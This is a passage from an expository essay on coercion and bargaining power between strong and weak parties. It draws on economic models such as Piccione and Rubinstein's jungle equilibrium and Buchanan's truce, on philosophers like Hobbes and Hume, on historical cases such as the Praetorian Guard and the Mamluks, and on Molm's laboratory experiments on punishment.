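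Emerson's weaker party could also make the stronger one want more from the relation, but this can backfire, because making the crop more valuable to A also makes it more worth stealing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that greater demand for labor similarly increases coercion. An employer who wants more effort must reward success more often, so coercion saves him more in wages. Workers who become more useful to a particular employer can expect that employer to coerce them more, which gives them a reason to limit how well they learn the job.

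Emerson's example avoids this problem because the group gives its most valued member prestige, which he can't extort. Prestige can also protect other things. Suppose A values B's esteem at 40 and would lose it by raiding the crop. A would then lose 50 by using force instead of 10, and B can charge up to 70 instead of 30. So it helps B if A needs something from B that A would lose by using force anywhere in the relation.

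The remaining operation is to deprive A of other suppliers, usually through a coalition. If five farmers agree only not to sell, A can still raid their full barns. If they agree to fight for one another, A must fight all five to raid any of them. If that raises A's cost of raiding from 10 to 60, each farmer could charge up to 80. Blau had this sort of coalition in mind.

When A needs labor, a shortage of other workers can make coercion more or less likely. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery was more likely where labor was scarce, because free workers would have been expensive. Other scholars argued that the labor shortage after the Black Death weakened serfdom, because serfs could find something better. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, and discourages it by improving their options elsewhere. Coercion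 increases if the effect on the price is larger. In Emerson's theory, by contrast, being harder to replace could only have helped the workers.

B can also make the benefit less valuable to anyone who seizes it. The engineer could memorize her notebook and burn it. The firm would then need her to act, but it would also have a reason to threaten her in person, which would be worse for her than a burglary.

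### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that A knows what force would cost. Suppose nothing is lost under duress, V is 100, and A thinks the cost is equally likely to be 10 or 50. If A cares only about the average, A will pay at most 30, even to an owner who could make a raid cost 50. That owner would therefore do better to let A see the guards, while an owner who could make a raid cost only 10 may do better to keep A uncertain.

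A can also misjudge how much to demand. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, which models threats backed by military power, concludes that greater power leads coercers to make riskier demands, so their threats fail more often. Coercers demand less when they believe the target is resolute. A weak party with a reputation for stubbornness may therefore get better terms than its strength would justify.

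The formula also describes a single encounter in which A keeps any promise to pay, but the United States often broke such promises. Carlos and colleagues count as many as five successive land transfers in a single present-day county, and report that broken terms caused much of the renegotiation of treaties. A seller who expects this will value a promise of 30 at less than 30. The formula leaves out what B might have produced later, although a farmer who loses his harvest in autumn may not sow in spring. It also treats the cost of force as fixed, although B can raise it by building a wall and A can then lower it by buying a ladder.

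## What do economic models predict when the strong may take from the weak?

Economists were slow to study what happens when the strong can take from the weak. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, a 1993 address to fellow economists, Jack Hirshleifer complained that their main tradition had "almost entirely overlooked" crime, war and politics. None of the three words appears in the index of Alfred Marshall's classic textbook *Principles of Economics*. Yet people can make a living by taking what others have produced as well as by producing things to sell. Hirshleifer also thought that potential conflict affects peaceful deals, since what a country can get by diplomacy depends largely on what would happen in a war.

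The limit of qV + f on what a weaker party can charge applies to one pair of people and one benefit. Economists have since built models that predict what everyone will have once nobody can gain by taking more.

### Three people and three houses

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) changes only the starting point of the standard market model, replacing what each person owns with a ranking of everyone by strength, which everyone knows. A stronger person can take anything a weaker one holds without losing anything, and the weaker person can never take anything back.

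A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which nobody wants something that a weaker person holds or that is unclaimed. If each person has one house, this means that nobody prefers a weaker person's house to their own.

Suppose Ana is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Cleo. There are three houses, one by a lake, one on a hill and one beside a busy road, and each has room for one person.

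| Person, strongest first | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lake | Hill | Road |
| Ben | Lake | Hill | Road |
| Cleo | Hill | Lake | Road |

In the jungle equilibrium, Ana has the lake house, Ben has the hill house and Cleo has the one by the road. Ben would rather have the lake house and Cleo would rather have either of the other two, but neither can evict someone stronger. No other arrangement would last, because Ana would take the lake house from anyone else who held it, and Ben would then take the hill house from Cleo if she had it.

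People can reach the same outcome without taking turns choosing in order of strength. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *No Prices No Games!*, describe a process in which everyone starts without a house and goes to the best one they might be able to hold. Ana and Ben both go to the house by the lake, where Ana wins, while Cleo moves into the one on the hill. Ben then evicts Cleo, who goes to the one by the road. With n people, the process takes at most n rounds.

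Now suppose that the law protects ownership, and that Cleo owns the lake house, Ana the hill house and Ben the one by the road. Ana and Cleo each want the other's house, so they swap. Both get their first choice because each needs something from the other. Ben stays by the road because nobody wants his house. In the jungle, Ana wants the lake house just as much, but she can take it without giving Cleo anything in return. Ana loses nothing by using force, and the house isn't damaged, so Cleo has no leverage.

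### What efficiency means for Cleo

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a jungle equilibrium always exists and that, under standard assumptions, it is efficient. An arrangement is efficient if no feasible alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off.

The proof for houses is short. Suppose a different arrangement hurt nobody, and consider the strongest person whose house changes. Everyone stronger keeps the same house, so this person already had their favorite of the houses left by those stronger people. The change must therefore make them worse off, which contradicts the supposition.

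The argument requires that nobody be indifferent between two houses. If Ana liked two houses equally and occupied the one Ben preferred, Ben would lose out without Ana gaining anything.

Efficiency is a weak recommendation. Leaving Cleo by the road is efficient because she can't move to the hill without sending Ben to the road, and it would still be efficient if the roadside house had no roof. The market arrangement, with Cleo on the hill and Ben by the road, is also efficient. Every efficient way of assigning the houses is the jungle equilibrium for some ranking of strength. If Cleo were stronger than Ben, for example, the jungle would produce the same result as the market did.

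Richter and Rubinstein give a starker example, in which people share a pie and each has an ideal amount. Suppose four people, from strongest to weakest, want 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of it. The first two get what they want, the third gets the remaining 10% and the fourth gets nothing. This is efficient, because any slice for the fourth person would have to come from somebody who wants it.

Rubinstein meant the model as a caution about how we judge markets, not as a defense of the jungle. In lectures, he asked his audience to imagine taking introductory economics at the University of the Jungle. Students in ordinary courses learn that markets are efficient, and he wanted them to notice that efficiency doesn't settle whether a market's results are good. Whether we approve of those results depends on who owned what to begin with, just as our view of the jungle's results depends on who is strong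 and why.

### What protects the weak in the jungle

Ben and Cleo have homes only because Ana can use just one house. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that everyone's consumption has a limit, and they acknowledge that without one the strongest person would get everything. They defend the assumption by pointing out that people can physically consume only so much. In their view, people who want unlimited wealth often want it for influence, display or status, which standard market models also leave out. That is a fair reply to an economist who prefers market models, but it is less reassuring to the weak, since a strong person who wants influence may never have enough.

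We could also interpret the limit as the most a person can guard. The strong would then not take some things they wanted. But the result might no longer be efficient, because a person who already has all they can guard may still be able to enjoy more.

On either interpretation, the weak get what the strong cannot use or hold, so they do better if their tastes differ from those of the strong. Because each person can hold only one house, Cleo can even gain if Ana wants hers. If Ana came to prefer Cleo's house by the road, she would have to leave the lake, Ben would move to the lake, and Cleo would get the hill, her first choice. If Ana could use all three houses, Cleo would be homeless.

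### What the jungle leaves out

In this model, when a stronger person wants a weaker person's home, the weaker one moves out. Piccione and Rubinstein say that they left out the cost of force just as market models leave out the cost of enforcing property rights. Rubinstein adds that a person who is sure to lose may give up their goods without a fight. But by setting the cost of force at zero, the model leaves out most of what could have protected the weak.

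The basic model also excludes coalitions, so Ben and Cleo cannot join forces to keep Ana away from the lake. And it assumes a consistent ranking of who can beat whom. Richter and Rubinstein imagine three people who differ in agility, speed and strength, and whoever is better on two of the three wins a fight. The first might then beat the second, the second the third, and the third the first. If all three want the same house, there is no equilibrium, because somebody can always evict the occupant.

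The model also omits production. The stock of goods is fixed, so the strong need not worry that their victims will stop working, unlike the economist Mancur Olson's ruler, who taxes his subjects lightly enough to keep them productive. Piccione and Rubinstein sketch an extension in which the strong can also redirect people's labor, but it leaves out a coerced worker's choice of how hard to work. Rubinstein expected some readers to object that labor differs from other goods, and he cited the long history of slavery in reply, but that history shows only that people can compel labor.

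Piccione saw a different problem, which is that production could make the jungle wasteful. If there are several ways to make what the strongest person wants, that person has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for everyone else.

### Threats and the disagreement point

The jungle model does not include bargaining, but people who can take often prefer to negotiate. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to cases in which the parties can make threats. The threats determine the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. The economists Esteban and Sakovics describe the disagreement point as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement.

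Suppose that A and B can earn $100 together but only if they agree on how to split it. If each cares only about money, Nash's theory gives each of them their disagreement payoff plus half of what they gain by agreeing. When A would end up with a and B with b after a failure, A's share is:

(100 + a − b) / 2

If failure leaves both with nothing, each gets $50. Suppose A can threaten to burn down B's shed, which is worth $40, if they fail to agree. Then B's payoff from failure, b, is −40, and A gets $70. If burning the shed would also cost A $10, A gets $65. The threat helps A as long as carrying it out would hurt B more than A. B also has to believe that A would burn the shed despite losing $10.

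Neither can earn any of the $100 without the other's agreement, so they need each other as much as before. But B's share has fallen from $50 to $35, even though the shed is still standing.

### The Jungle Edgeworth Box

*Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) combines this idea with the jungle. An Edgeworth box is a diagram of all the ways two people can divide fixed amounts of two goods. In the paper's version, the stronger person can impose some of these divisions by force, and these make up the "coercion set". Property rights prevent the stronger person from imposing the other divisions, so the two can reach those only by agreement. A division is an equilibrium if the stronger person cannot gain by further coercion and the two cannot both gain by trading.

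Their example has 4 units of each good, which we can think of as sacks of grain and bolts of cloth. B, the weaker party, starts with all of it. Without force, A would have nothing to offer and would get nothing. But A can seize any bundle that satisfies:

4 × grain + 3 × cloth ≤ 16

Both parties prefer a mixture of grain and cloth. A's satisfaction is the amount of grain multiplied by the amount of cloth, and B's is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. With these preferences, some trade can benefit both parties unless each already has as much grain as cloth.

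First A uses force, and then they bargain. What A should seize depends on who is better at bargaining. Houba and Luttens work out the two extreme cases, in which one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer:

| Who makes the offer | What A seizes | What B has left | What A has after trade | What B has after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 grain, 2⅔ cloth | 2 grain, 1⅓ cloth | About 2.31 of each | About 1.69 of each |
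| A | 1 grain, 4 cloth | 3 grain, no cloth | 3¼ of each | ¾ of each |

When B makes the offer, A expects to gain nothing from the trade and so seizes the bundle A likes best. This produces the jungle equilibrium, from which they trade at about 0.87 sacks of grain per bolt of cloth. When A makes the offer, A seizes a bundle that A likes less, because it leaves B in a worse position. B then has no cloth and gives up 2¼ sacks for ¾ of a bolt, or three sacks per bolt. Between these extremes, A's best seizure shifts gradually from the first bundle to the second as A's bargaining power grows. Houba and Luttens conclude that the jungle equilibrium is rarely the right starting point for trade.

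Before the seizure, B needed nothing from A. Afterwards B needs cloth and A wants grain, so A has created a mutual need by force. Emerson's theory could describe the bargaining from that point on, including B's desperation for cloth, but most of the damage would already be done. The harm could be even greater if grain were useless to B without cloth, because A could seize the cloth and then end up with everything by making the offer.

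Force can also affect a deal when A can't use it at the start. Suppose that A has 4 sacks and half a bolt, and B has the other 3½ bolts. This division is outside the coercion set, so A can't seize anything. If force were impossible, A would accept as little as 1.41 of each good. But B can't safely make that deal, because it would put them inside the coercion set, where A could seize more. A secure deal has to give A more than 2²⁄₇ of each good, which leaves B with less than about 1.71 of each, compared with up to 2.59 if force were impossible.

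The boundary of the coercion set therefore protects B. If A could impose any division, B would end up with nothing, however much the two could have gained by trading. Houba and Luttens take the boundary as given in their main model, but they suggest in an appendix that it could depend on how much effort a confrontation takes and how likely it is to succeed.

*From Jungle to Civilized Economy* (Schwarz, 2019) assumes that the outcome of fights is uncertain, which changes the starting point for trade. When two people are equally likely to win, they settle on a division that follows a rule from the Talmud. Suppose one claims all of a 100-sack harvest and the other claims 50 sacks. The first keeps the 50 that the other doesn't claim, and they split the rest equally, so they get 75 and 25. The second person gets something because a fight would be risky for the first, even if the first needs nothing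 from them.

### Producing or fighting

The jungle model treats strength as fixed, but people can choose how much to invest in it. *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) models people who divide their resources between production and coercion. Skaperdas found that conflict isn't inevitable without property rights, even if the two sides meet only once, though one may dominate the other even while they cooperate.

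A simple example shows when they leave each other alone. A and B each have 100 days, and a day of farming produces one sack of grain. Either can spend days making weapons instead. The whole harvest is open to capture, and A's chance of winning it follows a formula from a survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), *Economics of Conflict*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G_B − G_A)))

Here G_A and G_B are the days each spends on weapons, and k measures how much weapons matter. If neither arms, the harvest is 200 sacks and each has an even chance of getting it, or they can split it.

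If A spends a day on weapons, the harvest shrinks by one sack and A loses half a sack on average, but A's chance of winning 200 sacks rises. A therefore has no reason to arm if a day's weapons raise that chance by 0.25 percentage points or less (0.5/200 = 0.0025). The first day raises it by about k/4, and later days add less, so neither side arms if k is at most 0.01.

When k is 0.008, neither A nor B arms. Suppose B then learns to grow three sacks a day. The harvest would now be 400 sacks if neither armed, so A has more to gain from weapons. B has less reason to arm than A, because B gives up three sacks for each day away from the field. In equilibrium, A spends about 65 days on weapons and B spends none. A expects about 210 sacks and B about 125, although B grows 300 of the 335.

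This fits Skaperdas's finding that, other things being equal, people whose resources are worth more in production have less power. In Emerson's theory, B's skill would give B power, but B can't withhold grain that A can capture.

The peaceful result depends on the formula for each side's chance of winning. In another common version, A's chance is G_A / (G_A + G_B), so one weapon against none guarantees victory and somebody will always arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such formulas from data, so we can't use the models to predict how often real people would leave each other alone. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) adds defenses, treating fortifications separately from offensive weapons. In its model, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody makes offensive weapons and property is completely secure.

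Even armed rivals often have reason to settle. The reasons Garfinkel and Skaperdas list are the destruction war causes, people's dislike of risk, and the gains from combining what the two sides have. The last of these is close to mutual need. *The Costs of Conflict* argues that many models distort their predictions about cooperation by treating the amount of destruction as fixed, as if a fistfight did as much damage as a tank battle. Trade doesn't always help, because people who can trade the resource they are fighting over may arm more heavily, and the resources spent on extra weapons can exceed the gains from trade.

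A longer future can also make war more attractive. Suppose that two equal rivals contest $100 a year and that neither can trust the other to disarm. If they settle, each gets $50 a year and spends $20 of it on weapons, which leaves $30. If they fight, they spend the same on weapons and destroy $40 of the first year's money, so each expects $10 that year. The winner then keeps the full $100 every year and needs no weapons. Since each side has an even chance of winning, each expects $50 a year after the first. Settling is better by $20 over one year, and the options are equal over two. Over three years, each side expects $110 from war and $90 from peace.

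## What keeps force out of ordinary bargaining?

Most people bargain every day without considering force. A customer who thinks a jeweler is asking too much for a ring leaves the shop. The short explanation, in Blau's "law and order" entry, is that the police protect the jeweler. But people had to set up the police, and it isn't obvious that they did so because they needed one another.

### Hobbes on the danger from the weak

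The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without a government. He granted that some are stronger or cleverer than others but thought the differences mattered little, because even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger.

This equality leads to war. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to band together to take it and perhaps kill him, and the invaders then face the same danger from the next group. Since everybody can see this coming, the safest course is to strike first. Even people content with what they have must do so, because a few others enjoy conquest for its own sake and will eventually overwhelm anyone who only defends.

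Hobbes defined war as any period when people know that others are ready to fight, just as bad weather means a run of wet days rather than one shower. Nobody farms or builds then, because nobody can count on keeping the results. There is no property, since each person has only what he can get, for as long as he can keep it. Hobbes pointed out to readers who thought this too gloomy that they locked their chests even inside their own houses.

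Hobbes's solution was for each person to give up the right to take whatever he likes, provided the others do the same. Anyone who gave it up alone would make himself prey. Promises are too easily broken to hold people to the agreement, so people need a common power that they all fear.

Mutual need has a place in Hobbes's argument, since he listed the desire for a comfortable life, and the hope of earning it by work, among the passions that incline people to peace. But a strong man who needs bread could get it by robbing bakers, and he gives up robbery because the bakers might kill him in his sleep, not because he needs their bread.

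In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes wrote that people set up a sovereign because none of them could rule the rest by force. If one man had had "power irresistible", he would have had no reason not to rule everybody as he saw fit. Hobbes was explaining why God may afflict innocent people such as Job, but the argument would apply to any ruler nobody could resist.

Hobbes needed only a rough equality, in which weaker people can make it dangerous to mistreat them even if they would lose a fight. An emperor commands far more force than his cook, but he still has to eat what the cook prepares, and the cook could poison him.

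### Hume's weaker creatures

David Hume, in "Of Justice" from his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), considered what would happen if that danger disappeared. He thought rules of property exist because they are useful and lapse where they are useless. Nobody divides up the air, because there is plenty for everyone, and nobody blames shipwrecked people for grabbing whatever will keep them afloat.

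Hume then imagined a species living among us whose members can reason but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but we would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and they could own nothing. They would have to immediately hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us.

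These creatures evidently have things we want, or there would be nothing to hand over. They can also follow orders, since Hume describes the relation as command and obedience. So Hume described a case in which being needed gives no protection, two centuries before Emerson tied need to power. Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume describes the creatures' position in what look like social terms, such as possession and obedience, yet denies that our dealings with them would count as society. On this reading, true society includes only people who are roughly equal, because their interests help settle the conventions.

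Hume mentions three real cases, including animals and Indigenous peoples. He thought that animals were plainly in this position. He wrote that Europeans were "tempted" by their superiority to imagine that Indigenous peoples were too, and that they threw off justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. His wording suggests that the Europeans were mistaken. The early American government recognized this mistake and bought land because war would have cost more.

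His remaining case is women. He thought that men acting together could keep women from owning property in any country, and that in many nations they did. But he believed that women could usually break up this alliance by their charm and share in men's rights. Here men's need gives women some protection even though women lack equal force. Each man wants something from a woman that he would rather she gave willingly, and this weakens his loyalty to the other men. The example is hopeful, but the alliance held in many nations, which is a reason not to rely on this kind of protection.

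Hume's observation about motives holds even if he was wrong about justice and the weak have rights whether or not they can fight. People who respect the rights of creatures who can't resist do so out of conscience and gain nothing by it.

### Rules that nobody bargained for

Hobbes and Hume asked what would happen without rules, but ordinary bargaining takes place among people who already have them. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim made this point against Herbert Spencer, who thought modern industrial societies could hold together through private bargains, with each person pursuing his own interest and the state doing little. Durkheim replied that self-interest joins people only while the exchange lasts, so two merchants who are partners today may become enemies tomorrow if that serves their interests better.

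Durkheim also argued that the parties to a contract never write all of it. Suppose two people agree on the sale of a house. The law already settles who is old enough to sign, what counts as fraud and perhaps who pays if the roof collapses before the buyer moves in, though they discussed none of this. They couldn't have created all these rules by an earlier contract, because that contract would have needed rules too. According to the summary in the University of Regina's *Sociology 318*, Durkheim held that contracts work because people have already established a social order.

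Durkheim noticed that law grew as people specialised and made more contracts with one another. If mutual need could replace rules, we might have expected law to shrink. Its growth suggests that mutual need can't replace rules but doesn't prove it, because more kinds of business will produce more kinds of dispute even among people who would never rob each other.

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons gave the puzzle its usual name, the "problem of order", in the 1930s. If people choose the most effective means to their own ends, they should often choose force or fraud, so a theory of self-interest has to explain why social life isn't a war. Parsons thought Hobbes's answer was inconsistent, because the people in it look only to their own advantage until they have to grasp the whole situation and agree on a sovereign. Parsons's own answer was that people absorb shared values as they grow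 up, so most customers never consider robbing the jeweler, even when the street is empty. That seems true of most customers, but it offers no protection against a strong party who doesn't share the values.

### Buchanan's truce

In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan tried to explain property without assuming shared values or equality. He imagined two people on an island with no law. Each can spend time producing food, guarding it or stealing the other's. Eventually, neither can gain by dividing his time differently. Each still owns nothing, but he can predict roughly what he will end up with, and Buchanan thought this gave them a starting point for bargaining.

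When two people waste effort guarding what they hold and stealing from each other, both can gain by agreeing to do less of it. Property comes after this first agreement, which is only a truce and doesn't require either of them to admit that the other deserves what he holds.

Buchanan gives a numerical example of this in the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. Suppose A has 10 units of goods in anarchy and B has 2. A truce saves enough effort to give them 15 and 7. Each gains 5, but B still gets less than half as much as A, because B would have so little without the truce.

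In Buchanan's example, A comes to think some years later that a return to anarchy would leave each of them with 6 units. By that estimate, B would lose only 1 unit if the truce ended, while A would lose 9. A may therefore accept a new division, 13 for A and 9 for B, to keep the peace. The terms can shift without either party wanting more or producing anything different.

If A instead came to expect 16 units from anarchy, the 15 that A gets from the truce would no longer be enough, and B would have to give up more than 1 unit to keep the truce. So a truce between unequal parties gives the weaker one no lasting guarantee, because a party that grows stronger can ask for more.

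Buchanan recognised that some people do better by stealing than by living on what they produce. They won't agree to respect property unless more productive people first give them some goods. If the difference in strength is very large, the strong may be able to kill the weak, but they may prefer to let them work and take nearly everything they make. An agreement between them then resembles a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan conceded that this was a "somewhat tortuous" interpretation of slavery. Being needed keeps the weak alive in this case but gets them little else.

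Being needed in peacetime may not help at all when the parties renegotiate the peace. Buchanan said that a concertmaster's skill might be worthless in anarchy. An orchestra may depend completely on its concertmaster, in Emerson's sense, while the truce holds, but she may have nothing to threaten anyone with if the truce breaks down.

A truce also gives each side a reason to cheat, since each would do best by stealing while the other kept the agreement. Two people can still keep a truce, because each knows that stealing would restart the fighting. In a large group, one thief hardly affects what everybody else does, so Buchanan expected people to appoint an enforcer. He compared the enforcer to a referee whom two boys ask to watch their game of marbles. But the enforcer has to be strong enough to punish the people who appointed him, and Buchanan saw no obvious way to constrain him.

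### Trade without an enforcer

Blau thought that people could begin to exchange without an enforcer or even a shared rule. In *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, he disagreed with the sociologist Alvin Gouldner about whether a norm of returning favors gets exchange started. Blau thought the norm only strengthened people's existing reason to return favors. Strangers who meet each have things the others could use, and anyone who wants to keep receiving help has to give some in return.

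His example is a man who keeps borrowing his neighbor's tools and never does him a favor in return. The man will find it harder to borrow them again, and the neighbor will probably complain to others, who will then hesitate to help him. People also begin with small favors, so they lose little if the other person turns out to be selfish, and they build trust gradually. On this account, mutual need produces at least the beginnings of order.

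The best evidence Blau offers is the Kula, a system of ceremonial exchange that the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski described among the Trobriand Islanders, who live off the coast of New Guinea. A man gives his overseas partner a valuable object and has to wait for a later expedition, often many months away, to receive a gift in return. The partner decides what return is fair. If the return gift disappoints the original giver, he may be angry, but he cannot force his partner to give more.

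So people can trade on trust for long periods with nobody to enforce repayment. The Kula is weaker evidence that need restrains force. Malinowski described how partners deal with a stingy return, and we can't tell from his description what would have happened if one island could have overrun the rest. The objects also matter as gifts, and a man who stole one would presumably not gain the same standing from it, so an object taken by force would probably have lost much of its value.

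Refusing to lend to the man with the borrowed tools punishes him only if he can't break into the neighbor's shed. Need and refusal can discourage cheating between people who don't take from each other, but they don't explain what stops those people from taking.

Blau seems to have accepted this, because later in the book he writes that exchange needs social norms against force and fraud to protect the trust it depends on. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who gave pairs of people a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the players couldn't communicate and were told to look after themselves, 36% made the trusting choice, and both players made it in only 13% of pairs.

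Order without a state is easier to find among parties that can fight back. Hobbes noted that kings have no common power above them and watch one another like gladiators, with forts and spies along their frontiers. Yet their subjects go on working, and he thought this situation much less miserable than anarchy among individuals. Houba and Luttens mention a 2006 model by Hafer in which people fight over land with no government. Those who already hold land gradually gain an advantage, even though attackers and defenders have the same technology. Something like secure property may develop this way, but the people in the model, like Hobbes's kings, can defend what they have.

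### Servants who held the weapons

Rulers had long faced Buchanan's difficulty with the enforcer. The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperors and was the strongest armed force in the city of Rome. An emperor needed the guards to keep him alive, and they needed an emperor for their pay, privileges and the large bonuses a new ruler usually gave them. By Emerson's definitions, each side had a great deal of power over the other.

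In March 193, a group of guards killed the emperor Pertinax, who had ruled for less than three months and had tried to tighten their discipline. According to the historian Cassius Dio, who was a senator at the time, the guards then sold the throne at auction. Pertinax's father-in-law bid up to 20,000 sesterces for each soldier, and Didius Julianus, a wealthy senator, won by offering 25,000.

The guards still needed an emperor, which is why they sold the position instead of abolishing it, but they didn't need Pertinax in particular. They were like Blau's large employer, who can do without any one worker. Pertinax couldn't protect himself by withholding what they wanted, because they could kill him and get it from the next man.

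Julianus ruled for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus, who commanded legions on the Danube, marched on Rome, and the Senate condemned Julianus to death. Severus then ordered the guards to assemble without their weapons, surrounded them with his own troops and dismissed them all. His larger army had broken the old guards' hold on the throne, but he still needed a guard, so he filled it with men from his legions.

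The sultans of Egypt tried to solve the problem by choosing soldiers who would depend on them for everything. Al-Salih Ayyub, who ruled in the 1240s, bought large numbers of enslaved boys, mostly Turkic Kipchaks from the steppe north of the Black Sea. His officers trained them as cavalry, and he freed them when they were ready to serve. These soldiers, the mamluks, had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to their master. He needed them badly too, especially after Louis IX of France invaded in 1249.

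Al-Salih died that November, and his mamluks played a leading part in defeating the French a few months later. His son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and began giving important posts to his own followers. The mamluks murdered him in May 1250. Aybak, one of al-Salih's former slave soldiers, became sultan that summer, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

Turanshah was looking for another supplier, which in peaceful bargaining would have reduced the mamluks' power. But the mamluks were armed and could see what he was doing, so his search gave them a reason to strike before their replacements were strong enough to stop them. They also went further than the Praetorians. They had needed a sultan for revenue and promotion, and they found that they could take the sultanate and provide both themselves.

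These cases are famous because the servants turned on their masters, so we can't use them to judge how often armed servants do so. Al-Salih's mamluks seem to have served him loyally while he lived. But both rulers were about as necessary to their soldiers as an employer can be, and in both cases the soldiers got rid of the ruler and kept what they had needed him for.

### Which protections need equality?

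Fear of retaliation protects only people who can do some harm. They can be far weaker than the other side, as the emperor's cook shows, but Hume's creatures can't do any harm, so it doesn't protect them. Buchanan's truce has a milder form of the same requirement, since the stronger side must lose something by fighting. The less it would lose, the worse the terms it can impose on the weaker side.

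A frail jeweler can threaten to stop trading with a powerful customer, as long as the customer can't use force, because the threat doesn't require strength. A common power such as the police can also protect the jeweler by stopping a gangster he couldn't stop himself. But the police then have to be stronger than the gangster, and the jeweler has to hope that they will keep using that strength to enforce the law.

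Compassion and shared values can keep a stronger party from using force even when the parties are not equal in any way. If nobody can resist the stronger party, nothing else protects what it could take or compel others to do. Compassion and shared values depend on what the stronger party cares about, and the weaker party doesn't strengthen them by becoming more useful.

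## What do people do in experiments when they can punish as well as reward?

In laboratory experiments, people rarely punish a partner for withholding rewards, even when they can. Linda Molm spent ten years finding out why, and her answer gives some support to the idea that need restrains coercion. Victims kept much less in other experiments, where they could not hit back.

### Molm's laboratory

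Molm objected to exchange theorists leaving punishment out, and she tried to bring it in with her book *Coercive Power in Social Exchange* (1997). The chapter *The early research* describes the project's two phases. Five experiments first compared power based on rewards with power based on punishments, and later ones tested a theory of why the two worked so differently.

Undergraduates sat alone in small rooms and made choices on computers. Each choice added a small sum to another student's earnings or took a small sum away. In *An experimental setting for studying power in exchange relations*, Molm admits that this looks trivial compared with what happens in a family or a dispute between countries. She thought the artificiality helped because she wanted to build and test a theory, not describe a particular case.

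Punishing a student reduced that student's earnings without increasing the punisher's. The punisher could gain only if the victim responded by giving more, so Molm was studying how people compel others to give, not how they take from them.

Each student chose whether to give something, without negotiating, and waited to see what came back, much as neighbors do with favors. Molm's chapter *A theory of coercion in social exchange* lists the other conditions: both sides could reward and punish, dealing with one partner meant giving up a chance to deal with another, and nobody could alter the network or avoid a partner's rewards or punishments.

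Within such a network, an experimenter can vary the two kinds of power separately. Suppose A can deal with B or C on each turn, while B has nobody else worth dealing with. A then has an advantage in reward power, for the reasons Emerson gave. If A can subtract ten cents from B and B can subtract only two from A, A also has an advantage in punishment power. (The sums are invented.)

### An advantage that people didn't use

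Emerson assumed that anybody with a power advantage would use it. In *The structural determination of power use*, Molm argues that this is true of the power to reward but not of the power to punish.

Whenever A spends a turn on C, B gets nothing, even if A didn't mean to put pressure on B. B then has a reason to be more generous to win A back. The child in Emerson's playground became the boss this way, without planning to. An advantage in punishment has no such side effect, because B loses nothing until A decides to punish, even if A has had the power to subtract ten cents from B on each of the last hundred turns. To use that power well, A would also have to watch B closely and punish B for failing to give.

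Molm then created conditions in which having an advantage in either kind of power did lead people to use it. Rewards and punishments now had equal effects on how much each person got from the other. Punishment had looked like the weaker kind of power mainly because people rarely used it.

This explains why people might punish clumsily, but not why they punish so rarely. Even students with a strong incentive to coerce punished very rarely, and they stopped before it could change their partners' behavior. In *Dependence and risk*, Molm attributed this to people's fear of losing what they have.

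Suppose a student receives 4 cents a turn from a partner. Punishing the partner is equally likely to raise this to 10 cents or to provoke the partner into giving nothing, so on average the student would gain 1 cent a turn by punishing. But people often mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. A student who minds losses twice as much will count the possible loss of 4 cents as 8, which is more than the possible gain of 6, and so won't punish the partner.

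A student who receives nothing from the partner has no rewards to lose by punishing. *Interpersonal Power* reports Molm's finding that, other things being equal, people with less reward power are more likely to punish. Molm compared them to muggers, who would get nothing from their victims without coercion. The first core finding in her last chapter, *Conclusions and implications*, is that people turn to coercion when they have trouble getting rewards, not because they are good at punishing.

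Need on its own seems to give people a motive for coercion. It becomes a restraint when the other side is meeting the need and could stop. A mugger may need money desperately, but his victim isn't giving him any, so he risks no rewards by making threats. The students in Molm's experiments, by contrast, held back because of the rewards they were already receiving.

Even the students who got less from the exchange seldom coerced their partners. In *The effects of coercion*, Molm says that fear of loss, dependence and norms of fairness all held them back. Dependence could restrain students with poor alternatives because they would have no good replacement for a partner who stopped giving altogether.

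Molm discusses fairness in *Injustice and risk*. People compare what they get with what they expected, or with what others like them receive, and become angry when they get less. A norm of fairness may therefore stop someone from punishing a partner who has behaved decently, but it could presumably also encourage someone who feels cheated to punish.

According to *Interpersonal Power*, experimenters have consistently found that people don't fully use an advantage in reward power either, partly because looking for other partners takes effort and partly out of commitment and concern for equity.

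### When coercion worked

Molm found that among people who depended on each other, coercion became more effective the more they used it, as long as the punishment followed a specific act and the punisher was consistent. Many theorists had argued the opposite. A student who loses money every time he fails to give can work out that giving will prevent the loss. Erratic punishments and empty threats look more like personal challenges, and make the victim more likely to resist, retaliate or abandon the relationship.

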